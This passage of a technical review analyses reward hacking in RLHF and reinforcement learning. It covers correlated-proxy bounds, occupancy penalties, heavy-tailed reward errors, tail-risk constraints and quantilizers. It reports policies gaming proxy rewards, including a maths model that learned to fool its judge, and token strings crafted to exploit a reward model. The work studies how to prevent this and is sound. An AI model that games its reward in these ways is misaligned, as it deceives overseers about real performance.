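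Laidlaw and colleagues also show that learning a reward accurately can produce this correlation. If the learned reward's mean squared error is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, both measured on the base policy's behaviour, then r is at least 1 − ε. An error of 40% of the variance therefore guarantees a correlation of at least 0.6. This lemma doesn't directly cover most chatbot reward models, which learn from people's choices between two replies to the same prompt. Those choices determine only the difference between the two scores. Adding a different constant to each prompt's scores would fit the choices equally well but could change the correlation across prompts.

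### The geometry of the bound

To compare the two rewards, we subtract the base policy's average from each and divide by its standard deviation under the base policy. We then treat each reward as a vector with one entry for each situation-action pair. We define the inner product of two vectors as the average of the products of their entries, weighting each situation-action pair by how often the base policy visits it. Both reward vectors then have length 1, and their inner product is the correlation r.

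A change of policy can also be represented as an arrow. Its entry for each state-action pair is the new policy's visit frequency divided by the base policy's, minus one. The arrow's length, D, is the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. The arrow's inner product with a reward arrow is the rise in that reward, in standard deviations. A developer can measure the rise in the proxy, x, by running both policies.

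The proxy arrow has a part of length r along the true reward and a part of length √(1 − r²) at right angles to it, which is the proxy's error. So

x = r × (true gain) + (gain from the error).

The gain from the error is largest if the policy change points entirely along the error, when it equals D × √(1 − r²). Rearranging gives Theorem 5.1 of *Correlated Proxies*:

true gain ≥ ( x − D × √(1 − r²) ) / r.

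The true gain must be positive if x exceeds D × √(1 − r²). For r = 0.6 and D = 1, that threshold is 0.8. If the proxy rises by 0.7, the lower bound is −0.17, so the true reward may have fallen. If the proxy rises by 0.9, the true reward rose by at least 0.17 standard deviations.

The proxy can rise by at most D, so the requirement is steep. At a correlation of 0.3, x has to be at least 95% of D, compared with 44% at 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. When x is at its maximum, the guaranteed gain is 0.33 × D for r = 0.6 but only 0.15 × D for r = 0.3, so the poorer proxy gives a weaker guarantee even though the bound divides by r.

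#### The exact worst case

The theorem is slightly pessimistic. It allows for a policy change that points entirely along the error, but such a change is at right angles to the true reward, so the true gain would be exactly zero. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead find the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation. Their result is

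true gain ≥ r × x − √(1 − r²) × √(D² − x²).

In the picture, a correlation of 0.6 is an angle of 53.1° between the proxy reward arrow and the true reward arrow. In the worst case, the true reward arrow lies on the opposite side of the proxy arrow from the policy change, so the angle between the policy change and the true reward is 53.1° plus the angle between the policy change and the proxy.

| | Proxy gain 0.7 | Proxy gain 0.9 |
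|---|---|---|
| Angle between policy change and proxy | 45.6° | 25.8° |
| Largest possible angle between policy change and true reward | 98.7° | 79.0° |
| Bound from Theorem 5.1 | −0.17 | 0.17 |
| Exact worst case | −0.15 | 0.19 |

The true reward must rise if the total angle is below 90°. This is the same condition as x > D × √(1 − r²), so the two bounds certify the same policies and differ only in the size of the guaranteed gain. Some reward with the right correlation attains Liu and colleagues' bound, so no proof using only r, x and D could certify more policies. To certify more, a developer would need further information about the true reward.

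The bounds can still rank policies differently. For a more cautious policy with x = 0.4 and D = 0.4, Theorem 5.1 gives a bound of 0.13, lower than the 0.17 it gives for the policy with x = 0.9. But the cautious policy's exact worst case is 0.24, higher than the other policy's 0.19.

#### Why smaller steps don't help

At the base policy, the bound and the true gain are both zero, so this is a touching bound. But its penalty grows in proportion to D, while the penalty in the policy-improvement bounds grows with the square of the step. If a policy fails the test, a policy whose visit frequencies lie halfway between it and the base policy also fails, because x and D are both halved, so the test depends only on the direction of the step. A smaller step limits how much true reward the policy can lose but gives no information about whether the proxy and the true reward agree in that direction.

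### Penalizing visits instead of actions

Multiplying the theorem's right-hand side by constants gives an objective for training:

maximize (expected proxy reward) − λ × D, with λ = σ × √(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues call their algorithm for this *occupancy-regularized policy optimization* (ORPO). D depends on how often each policy visits each situation, which nobody can usually calculate. ORPO therefore trains a second network, a discriminator, to tell the new policy's visits from the base policy's. The discriminator's output gives an estimate of the ratio of visit frequencies. The algorithm subtracts a charge based on this ratio from the proxy reward and trains the policy with PPO on the result.

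Chatbot training usually penalizes KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities, which is easy to compute. For a chatbot that answers one prompt with one reply, penalizing actions is equivalent to penalizing visits, because the model doesn't influence which prompts arrive. In longer tasks, small changes to actions can add up. In a simulator of diabetes patients, giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the action probabilities but moves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

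Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty of this general kind on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in every environment. In their counterexample, with r = 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.99, the base policy has a 1% chance per step of permanently leaving a good situation for a bad one that scores higher on the proxy. The new policy doubles this chance to 2%. The average KL divergence between the action probabilities is only 0.00026, but the proxy rises by 0.066 standard deviations and the true reward falls by the same amount. As the discount factor approaches 1, the divergence shrinks towards zero while the loss hardly changes. The occupancy measures differ much more, with D = 0.15, so the new policy would need a proxy gain of 0.12 to pass the test and would correctly fail it.

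They expect the distinction to matter more as language models begin to hold long conversations and use tools, because an agent's actions then affect what it sees next.

### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on the traffic and glucose simulators and on three other tasks. In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets the lockdown level and the proxy leaves out political cost. In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler makes all of them appear watered. For the chatbot task, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model in place of the true reward.

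The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. The occupancy column uses chi-squared divergence over situations and actions.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Action KL | Action chi-squared | Occupancy chi-squared | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
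| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as action | not run |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimizing the proxy without a penalty led to reward hacking every time. Penalizing actions prevented the collapse, but it did slightly worse than the base policy on the glucose task and about the same on the pandemic task. Penalizing visits beat the base policy on all four tasks where the two approaches differ. It achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward on the glucose task, but only 11% on the pandemic task.

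KL did better than chi-squared on the pandemic task, where a KL penalty on the situations visited gave the best result overall, −10.24. For the chatbot, chi-squared's advantage was mostly reliability. A separate language model compared the trained chatbots' replies with the base policy's and chose the chi-squared version's 52.8% of the time and the KL version's 51.5%. Across the five runs, the chi-squared figure stayed between 52.0% and 54.0%, while one KL run fell to 11.9%.

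#### Choosing the coefficient

For each type of penalty, the table reports the coefficient λ that gave the highest true reward. A developer who needs a proxy can't choose λ this way, because the true reward is unavailable. The choice sometimes matters a lot. On the traffic task, the best coefficient for the occupancy penalty gave −1.15, while a coefficient a quarter as large gave −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty.

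The theorem offers a way to set λ without the true reward if the developer knows r. Setting λ equal to σ is enough for any positive correlation, and this was the strongest penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues tried. On the traffic task it scored −1.85, worse than the best coefficient but better than the base policy.

On the glucose task, the same cautious setting scored −113.3, below the base policy's −72.6. This could not have happened if training had maximized the objective and the theorem's conditions had held. The base policy scores zero on the bound, so the maximum is at least zero, and a policy with a bound of at least zero can't be worse than the base policy. Training may have failed to find the maximum, the discriminator may have misjudged D, or the policy may have reached situations the base policy never does. The published results don't show which. Halving the coefficient gave −50.9,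 so the method can work well on this task, but the theorem alone did not make the training run safe.

The chatbot experiment follows the theorem less closely because it penalizes the chi-squared divergence itself rather than its square root, so the formula for λ doesn't apply. Together, the experiments are good evidence that penalizing unusual visits helps. But the tables report true reward, not the bound, so they don't show how many of these policies the theorem would have certified.

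### Worst-case results

Liu and colleagues calculated the worst case for policies trained in the same five environments. They compared ORPO, a version of ORPO with much longer discriminator training, and their own *max-min* method, which trains the policy to maximize the exact worst case. The table gives the worst-case change in true reward, in standard deviations, with the base policy at zero. Their assumed correlations are in brackets.

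| Task | ORPO | ORPO, longer discriminator training | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (0.3) | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic (0.7) | −5,310,000 | −4,460,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (0.9) | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot (0.4) | −1.84 | not run | −0.10 |
| Tomatoes (0.4) | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |

Every figure is negative, so none of these policies is certified at the assumed correlation. Using Theorem 5.1 would not change that, because both bounds certify the same policies. Max-min made the worst case much less bad on four tasks, and longer discriminator training did better on the tomato task.

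The actual results were much better than the worst cases. On the traffic task, ORPO improved the true reward by 16.9 standard deviations, and max-min improved it by 12.7. On the pandemic task, max-min finished 1.25 above the base policy, but ORPO finished 1.0 below it, which counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

The smaller figures may not be near misses. No reward can rise by more than D of its standard deviations. The max-min chatbot's reported proxy gain and worst case imply a D of about 1, but its reported true gain is 5.4. Either the estimate of D is much too low or the columns use different scales.

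The assumed correlations are also a problem. Liu and colleagues criticize ORPO for choosing its coefficient by true reward. To avoid using the true reward, they tried several values of the correlation, r, and chose the one whose policy had the best worst case. But r is determined by the two rewards and the base policy, not by the developer. For a policy that raises the proxy, assuming a higher r improves the calculated worst case. The max-min traffic policy's worst case is −2,795 if r is 0.1, −268 if r is 0.3 and −22 if r is 0.9.

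#### Knowing what the reward depends on

The worst case was positive when they assumed more about the true reward. In the linear version of max-min, the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars, with no negative weights. The worst case over such rewards was +0.20 on the traffic task and +0.65 on the pandemic task.

These guarantees depend on the right list of features. In the pandemic task, both the proxy and the feature list used in training left out political cost. When Liu and colleagues evaluated the same policies with the features of the true reward, the worst cases fell to −0.12 for traffic and −0.17 for the pandemic. Proxies are often wrong because they leave out a feature, so a developer should be especially careful about assuming the list is complete.

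### Checking the conditions

To use the bound, a developer needs the proxy gain x, the correlation r, the distance D, and assurance that the new policy does nothing the base policy would never do. Of these, only x is easy to measure.

Estimating the correlation r requires true-reward scores for a sample of the base policy's behaviour, perhaps from expert reviewers. Liu and colleagues suggest calculating a confidence interval for r with a standard formula, Fisher's transformation, and using the lower end. If 100 labelled examples give a correlation of 0.60, the 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.71. At the lower end, the policy with x = 0.9 and D = 1 needs a proxy gain of 0.889, so it just passes. With 50 examples and the same correlation, the lower end falls to 0.39 and the required gain rises to 0.922, so the policy fails.

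This is a realistic amount of labelling for short tasks. But the formula assumes independent examples and roughly bell-shaped data. Successive moments of one car journey aren't independent, and a few rare, very bad outcomes can largely determine the true correlation without appearing in the sample. The labels must also measure what the developer cares about. If reviewers overlook the same problems that the proxy fails to measure, the estimated correlation will be too high.

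The bound guarantees nothing if the new policy visits a situation, or takes an action, that the base policy never does. The correlation doesn't limit the true reward there, so the worst case is infinitely bad. Liu and colleagues left trajectories with such visits out of their worst-case calculations and separately reported how often the visits occurred. For ORPO on the traffic task, the rate was about 4 in 10,000, and longer discriminator training cut it to about 2 in 10,000. Max-min had no such visits on that task, but every method had some on the tomato task.

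A sample can reveal a violation of this condition but can't rule one out, and something absent from the sample may be rare under the base policy rather than impossible. A language model normally gives every possible token a nonzero probability, so it formally satisfies the condition. Replies that are almost impossible under the base policy therefore make D very large instead of violating the condition.

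The discriminator estimates the logarithm of the ratio of visit frequencies. Calculating the distance D requires exponentiating this estimate, so an error of 1 in the logarithm changes the ratio by a factor of 2.7. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the discriminator with the exact values in the glucose environment and found a close match. But to keep training stable, they discard the highest and lowest 1% of values when they estimate the divergence.

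Trimming the highest values can remove nearly all of the divergence from the estimate. Suppose the new policy spends 0.5% of its time in situations that it visits 10,000 times as often as the base policy does, and otherwise behaves the same. Then D is about 7, but the trimmed estimate is close to zero. With r = 0.6, certification requires a proxy gain of 5.7 standard deviations, but under the trimmed estimate almost any gain would appear to be enough.

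Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the discriminator's average error that shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so reducing the bound tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data. The average is weighted by how often the base policy visits each situation, so the dangerous situations barely affect it. In the same example, a discriminator that missed these situations completely would have an average error of only about 0.005.

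Only the finished policy needs to pass this test. Theorem 5.1 holds for every policy that meets the coverage condition, so it doesn't matter how the developer chose λ or how many versions they trained. The developer could sensibly train with several values of λ, estimate D for each resulting policy on fresh data without trimming, and keep the base policy if none passed. The estimate of D is the hardest part to defend, because its errors are likely to make the policy look safer than it is.

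### When the bound cannot rise above zero

Even with perfect measurements, the bound may not certify any policy. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy improves on the base policy in both the proxy and the true reward, but no policy has a bound above zero.

Their example for r = 0.5 can be recast as a chatbot. Two thirds of the messages it receives are questions, which it can answer in detail or briefly. The rest are greetings, which always get the same reply. The base policy answers half the questions in detail, so the three outcomes (a detailed answer, a brief answer and a greeting reply) are equally common.

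| Outcome | Proxy | True reward | Another possible true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Brief answer | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Greeting | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Both possible true rewards have a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy. If the chatbot switches to answering every question in detail, the proxy rises by 0.41 standard deviations, but D is 0.82, so certification requires a rise of 0.71. The switch gains 0.82 under the first true reward, for which it is the best possible change, and loses 0.41 under the second. The bound can't certify the switch because the correlation is the same in both cases. Switching to brief answers lowers the proxy, so the bound can't certify that either.

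Laidlaw and colleagues reply that optimizing the bound still prevents reward hacking, since the policy with the highest bound is at least as good as the base policy. They are right, and this is an advantage over training on the proxy alone. In the example, though, the policy with the highest bound is the base policy, so a developer could get the same guarantee by not training at all. The guarantee is also only relative to the base policy. If the base policy gives dangerous advice, a new policy that earns at least as much true reward may still be unsafe.

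They also rely on their experiments to show that the bound can often be raised in realistic environments. The experiments show that the true reward often rises, but Liu and colleagues' negative worst cases suggest that these improvements usually aren't guaranteed.

For chatbots, a better measurement can sometimes solve the problem. Much of the proxy's variation in the example comes from whether a message is a greeting, which the chatbot can't control. Subtracting the base policy's average score on each prompt from each reward removes this variation without changing which policies are better. The first true reward then has a correlation of 1 with the proxy, so the bound certifies the full gain of 0.82, while the other has a correlation of −1. The developer could therefore find out which case applies by having reviewers score both kinds of answer to the same questions, but not by estimating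 the original correlation from a larger sample.

### Training without staying close

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note that some recent projects drop the KL penalty on distance from the base policy when fixed rules check the answers, because the penalty slows learning. They propose penalizing the size of the training gradient instead. This steers the policy away from narrow peaks in the proxy, where a small change in the answer causes a large change in the score.

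In one test, a language model judged a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to school mathematics problems. When trained without a penalty, the smaller model learned to fool the judge, and its real accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With a KL penalty it reached 55.5%, and with the gradient penalty 67.8%. When fixed rules checked the answers instead, the three methods scored 72.9%, 72.4% and 75.7% respectively. So a KL penalty can prevent a collapse, but other methods can too, and they may work better.

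Ackermann and colleagues prove a lower bound on the proxy's error that grows with the share of nearby answers whose scores differ too sharply. The gradient penalty is meant to reduce that share, but lowering a lower bound on error doesn't limit the error itself, so the theory doesn't replace the missing certificate. They acknowledge that a policy could still settle where the proxy is smooth and wrong. Their proof also assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which language models don't have, so the case for the method rests on its experimental results.

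## How a good average can hide rare harm

Expected reward, the true objective in most of these bounds, can rise while a rare, severe harm becomes far more common. Suppose training improves a chatbot's ordinary answers by 0.5 units of reward per conversation, but also makes a harm that lowers reward by 1,000 units happen once in ten thousand conversations instead of once in a billion. The expected loss from the harm rises from 0.000001 to 0.1 units per conversation, so expected reward still rises by about 0.4, and a proof that it rose would be correct. With a million conversations a day, the harm goes from happening about once every three years to 100 times a day.

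### One rare event, two divergences

Let q be the probability of the harm under the base policy (10^−9) and p its probability after training (10^−4). The event adds

p × log(p/q) = 0.0001 × 11.5 ≈ 0.001

to the KL divergence, and

p²/q = 10^−8 / 10^−9 = 10

to the chi-squared divergence.

The two divergences also give very different limits on the expected loss. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.001 allows a total variation distance of up to about 0.023, so the expected loss could have risen by up to 23 units, 230 times the actual rise. With chi-squared divergence, the rise is at most the square root of the divergence times the standard deviation of the loss under the base policy. That gives 3.16 × 0.0316 = 0.1, which equals the actual rise. But to calculate the standard deviation, a developer must already know how often the base policy causes the harm.

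In practice, a developer estimates both divergences from samples, which usually contain no harmful reply. One way to estimate chi-squared divergence is to average the ratio of new to base probability over the new policy's replies and subtract one. A sample of 1,000 replies has a 90% chance of containing no harmful reply, in which case the chi-squared and KL estimates are both close to zero. If the sample contains one harmful reply, its ratio of 100,000 raises the chi-squared estimate to about 100, ten times the true value. Sampling from the base policy is worse, since even a million replies have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of including a harmful one.

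Missing the event makes D look far too small, which undermines Laidlaw and colleagues' lower bound on true reward, just as trimming the highest ratios does.

### Low training error, high regret

Rare cases cause similar trouble when a developer learns the reward from data. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, asked when an accurate reward model guarantees a good policy. They use two measures:

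training error = average of |learned reward − true reward| over the data distribution, divided by the range of the true reward

regret = (best possible J − J of the trained policy) / (best possible J − worst possible J).

Regret is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the worst. A data distribution counts as *safe*, for an error limit ε and a regret limit L, if every reward model with a training error of at most ε leads to a policy with regret below L. A single reward model within the error limit that leads to regret of L or more makes the distribution unsafe.

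Their illustration is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers can come in many styles, including one that replaces every space with a cat emoji. Suppose a refusal has a true reward of 1 and a harmful answer has a true reward of 0. Harmful answers in the emoji style make up 1 in 10,000 training examples. If the reward model wrongly scores them 1.01 and gets everything else right, its training error is about 0.0001. The policy that maximizes the learned reward always gives harmful answers in the emoji style, so its regret is 1.

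The general result is that a data distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and everything that policy does makes up less than ε of the data. A mistake about that policy's behavior barely affects the training error because the behavior is rare in the data, but optimization then makes it common.

#### How much coverage is enough

If the data give every action in every situation some probability, a small enough training error does guarantee low regret. Fluri and colleagues prove that it is sufficient to have

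ε < m × L × s / √2,

where m is the probability of the rarest situation-action pair in the data and s is a scale factor that never exceeds 1. They also show that this condition is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

If the rarest pair has a probability of one in a billion and the regret limit is 0.1, the training error must be below 7 × 10^−11 of the reward range. Spreading the data evenly would not help much, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^14 three-token answers, so the probability of the rarest one is at most about 10^−14.

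Sometimes no data distribution is safe. Suppose there are 100 harmful policies, each answering every prompt in its own style. The 100 styles cannot each make up more than 1% of the data, so with an error limit of 1%, at least one style is always rare enough to cause the problem.

#### What regularization changes

Fluri and colleagues also consider training with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. They prove that with full coverage and a small enough error, the penalized policy has lower regret than the reference policy, provided the reference policy is not already optimal for the true reward with the penalty included. But for a fixed error limit, the negative result still holds. It requires the harmful behaviour to be rarer in the data than it would need to be without the penalty, by a factor that depends on the penalty, and the reward model must overrate that behaviour by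 more.

Under a KL penalty, a reward model error that is tiny on average can still make a harmful reply much more likely. The optimal policy multiplies each reply's base probability by exp(learned reward / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales. Suppose λ is 0.1, and the base policy gives a harmful reply with probability 10^−9 and otherwise refuses. If the reward model scores the harmful reply 2.15 instead of 0, and this is 1.15 more than it scores a refusal, the harmful reply's probability rises to 10^−4. If the training data come from the base policy, this mistake adds only about 2 × 10^−9 to the training error.

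Limiting the learned reward to between 0 and 1 would help. With λ = 0.1, no reply could then become more than e^10 (about 22,000) times as likely as before. With λ = 0.01, the limit would be e^100, which is too large to offer practical protection.

For RLHF, which learns the reward from human preferences between answers, they prove that the data are unsafe if every prompt has some bad answer that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. Language models plausibly meet this condition because they put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers.

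These are worst-case results that treat training as a black box and don't estimate how likely it is to produce such a reward model. A network that has learned to penalize harmful answers in many styles may well penalize them in the emoji style too. Fluri and colleagues therefore call their results "weak evidence" that current alignment methods are not ready for high-stakes use.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

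In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) wrote the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and asked whether a KL penalty stops the policy from exploiting the error. The answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than every decaying exponential as t grows, for example like t^−3. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*, like the normal distribution.

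If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any target and any KL limit above zero, some policy within the limit has an average proxy reward above the target. The proof uses a policy that raises the probability of rewards above t to c/t, which adds about c or more to the average. Its KL divergence from the base policy is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability rises, and under a heavy tail this shrinks to zero as t grows.

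The table works this out for c = 10. The average proxy reward rises by about 10 or more in every case.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, light tail (e^−t) | KL, heavy tail (t^−3) | Chi-squared, heavy tail (t^−3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9.9 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.0024 | 10 million |
| 10 million | 1 in a million | 10.0 | 0.00003 | 1 billion |

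With the heavy tail, the KL penalty almost disappears while the chi-squared divergence becomes very large. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average under these policies ends up no higher than under the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The theorems for light-tailed rewards are more encouraging. If a reward is light-tailed, a limit on KL divergence limits how far its average can move. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward is light-tailed and has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

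Independence is a strong assumption. In their counterexample, the true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. But a very high proxy score nearly always comes from a mediocre reply with a large error, so selecting for high scores brings the average true reward back to zero.

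The heavy-tailed theorem shows that bad policies exist within the KL limit, but training won't necessarily find one. Kwa and colleagues say whether it does depends on how training proceeds.

### Measurements of reward tails

Kwa and colleagues also measured two open reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, and so did the smaller model's scores on random strings of tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random strings did too. They then searched for strings that Starling scored highly. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the Llama model was extremely unlikely to write it. Changing the Llama model to write it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

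The measured rewards therefore looked light-tailed, which suggests light-tailed errors but does not prove them. A sample of 16,000 also can't show what happens once in a billion replies. *Best-of-Tails*, a 2026 method for choosing among sampled replies, faces the same difficulty when it estimates the shape of the tail for each prompt. Using only the few most extreme scores reduces bias but makes the estimate noisier, according to the paper.

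More recent measurements of ordinary replies agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B on a small model's attempts at competition mathematics. In nine further examples, the top 20% of scores fitted the tail of a normal curve, although the rest of the distribution was irregular.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, attacked the same reward model by training a policy to find token sequences with abnormally high scores. These sequences can be nonsense. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became heavier than normal. A second reward model's score for the same text rose at first and then fell.

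The attack was artificial because it passed tokens straight to the reward model without the prompt. It also measured the tail under the trained policy, whereas Kwa and colleagues' theorem concerns the base policy. Still, it is good evidence that real reward models have large errors that ordinary samples don't reveal but optimization can find.

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more strongly. The order-2 version is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence. For the one-in-a-billion event, it is log 11, or 2.4, compared with 0.001 for KL. In their attack experiment, the second model's score levelled off under Rényi penalties instead of falling. Part of this may be due to a stronger overall penalty, because they used the same coefficient throughout and Rényi divergences of these orders are never smaller than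 KL. They also prove that, under many heavy-tailed distributions, limiting the Rényi divergence limits how far the proxy reward can rise, but this puts no lower bound on the true reward.

#### Failures with light tails

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) found that best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, can fail even without heavy tails. They used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers were often more spread out.

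If both sets of scores are normally distributed and the wrong answers are more spread out, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

N = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

Suppose correct answers score 1 unit higher on average, and the standard deviation for wrong answers is 0.3 larger. The crossover comes at about 260 samples. As the number of samples grows far beyond that, accuracy falls towards zero, although a correct answer still beats a wrong one in most one-to-one comparisons. This example violates the independence assumption in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, because the size of the error depends on whether the answer is right.

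### Training on the worst outcomes

An obvious reply is to optimize conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share α of outcomes, instead of the overall average. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a form of RLHF that maximizes CVaR. In the chatbot example, if we count only losses from the harm, training raises the average loss over the worst 0.01% of conversations from 0.01 to 1,000, while the average loss over all conversations after training is 0.1.

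The developer has to choose α without knowing how rare the harm is. If α is 1%, the average loss over the worst 1% of conversations is only 10, because 99 of every 100 are harmless. A very small α is hard to sample. If it is 0.01%, a batch of 1,000 replies has only about a one in ten chance of including any from the worst 0.01%.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses this with a separate, learned sampling distribution that produces low-reward outputs more often, so the model gets more training on rare failures. The method depends on finding the failures and on a reward model that scores them low. If the reward model gives the emoji style high scores, CVaR counts harmful answers in that style among the best outcomes.

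#### Constraints on harm

Another reply is to treat harm as a constraint instead of trading it off against helpfulness. Safe-RLHF does this, but *Certifiable Safe RLHF* describes that constraint as a limit on expected cost, which is still an average. The chatbot's expected cost of 0.1 would satisfy a threshold of 0.2.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter condition, *first-order stochastic dominance*. For every cost level, the new policy must be no more likely than the reference policy to exceed it. The chatbot would fail this condition because costs above 999 have become more likely.

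Chittepu and colleagues train with a constraint that is weaker than dominance. They rank each policy's costs from lowest to highest, compare the two rankings position by position, add up the amounts by which the new policy's costs are lower, and require the total to reach a set level. The total ignores positions where the new policy's costs are higher. Suppose every reply from the reference policy costs 2, while the new policy's replies cost 1 in 99.99% of cases and 1,000 in the rest. The total is 0.9999 (a reduction of 1 over 99.99% of replies), so the new policy passes at any level up to that, despite the rare harm. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not by itself certify dominance.

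In the paper's experiments, the method produced less harmful replies than Safe-RLHF, including on a separate set of harmful requests, and stayed competitive on helpfulness. It is probably a better training objective than the average cost. But it estimates costs from samples with a learned model, so it can miss an event that the model scores wrongly or that doesn't appear in the samples.

A literal hard constraint would forbid every harmful reply. To enforce it, a developer needs a check that recognizes all harmful replies, because the constraint does not limit any style of reply that the check misses.

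### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* limits how much more likely any action can become, so nobody has to recognize the harmful ones. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced it in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. The quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top share q, in proportion to their base probabilities. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as before. Multiplying each action's probability by its cost and adding up gives

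expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ expected cost of the base policy / q,

for any cost that is never negative.

If q is 1%, the probability of the one-in-a-billion harm can rise to at most 1 in 10 million, and the expected loss to at most 0.0001, compared with 0.1 for the trained chatbot. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the base policy is 4.6 and its chi-squared divergence is 99, while the chatbot's are 0.001 and 10. The chatbot could therefore meet a limit on either divergence that the quantilizer exceeds, although the quantilizer is far less likely to cause this harm. The quantilizer's protection comes from capping the probability ratio at 100, which for the chatbot reached 100,000.

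Best-of-N sampling has a similar cap. It chooses one of N answers drawn from the base policy, so no answer becomes more than N times as likely as it was under that policy.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the guarantee as a lower bound on the true objective. Suppose the true reward is the proxy reward minus a hidden cost, and the base policy's average hidden cost is at most k. Then

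J(quantilizer) ≥ (quantilizer's average proxy reward) − k/q.

Suppose k is 0.2 and the proxy reward averages 5 across all the base policy's actions, 9 across the top 10% and 12 across the top 1%. The lower bound is 7 for the top 10% but −8 for the top 1%. The base policy's J can't exceed 5, so choosing from the top 10% provably improves on it. Taylor also proved that, under these assumptions, no other strategy with the same cap on probability ratios has a better guarantee.

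#### What the guarantee assumes

The base policy must rarely cause the harm. If 1% of its actions are harmful and those actions have the highest proxy rewards, a quantilizer with q = 1% chooses a harmful action every time.

The bound also assumes that actions have no large hidden benefits. Otherwise, hidden benefits could offset severe hidden harm in the base policy's average and make k look small. If an action can have a hidden benefit of up to c, the lower bound falls by c × (1 − q)/q. In the example, c = 1 lowers it from 7 to −2. If hidden harm and hidden benefits are both unlimited, only imitating the base policy has a guarantee. *When to Use Quantilization* argues that this unlimited case is the right model for fully general autonomous tasks, because actions can have complex effects long afterwards.

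Repeated decisions weaken the cap. If a system quantilizes each of ten successive decisions with q = 10%, a sequence of actions can become 10^10 times as likely, enough to make a one-in-a-billion sequence common. Choosing among whole replies avoids this within one reply, but the problem returns over a long conversation. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions, but it assumes that the harms are independent.

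Carey tested quantilizers on a simulated car, a hopping robot and a pinball game. In all three, they earned more true reward than agents trained to maximize the proxy, but they clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping robot, with q = 1%. Pinball was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee, and there the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, but these were neural networks trained to copy the highest-scoring demonstrations. Nothing in the training enforced a cap on how much more likely an action could become.

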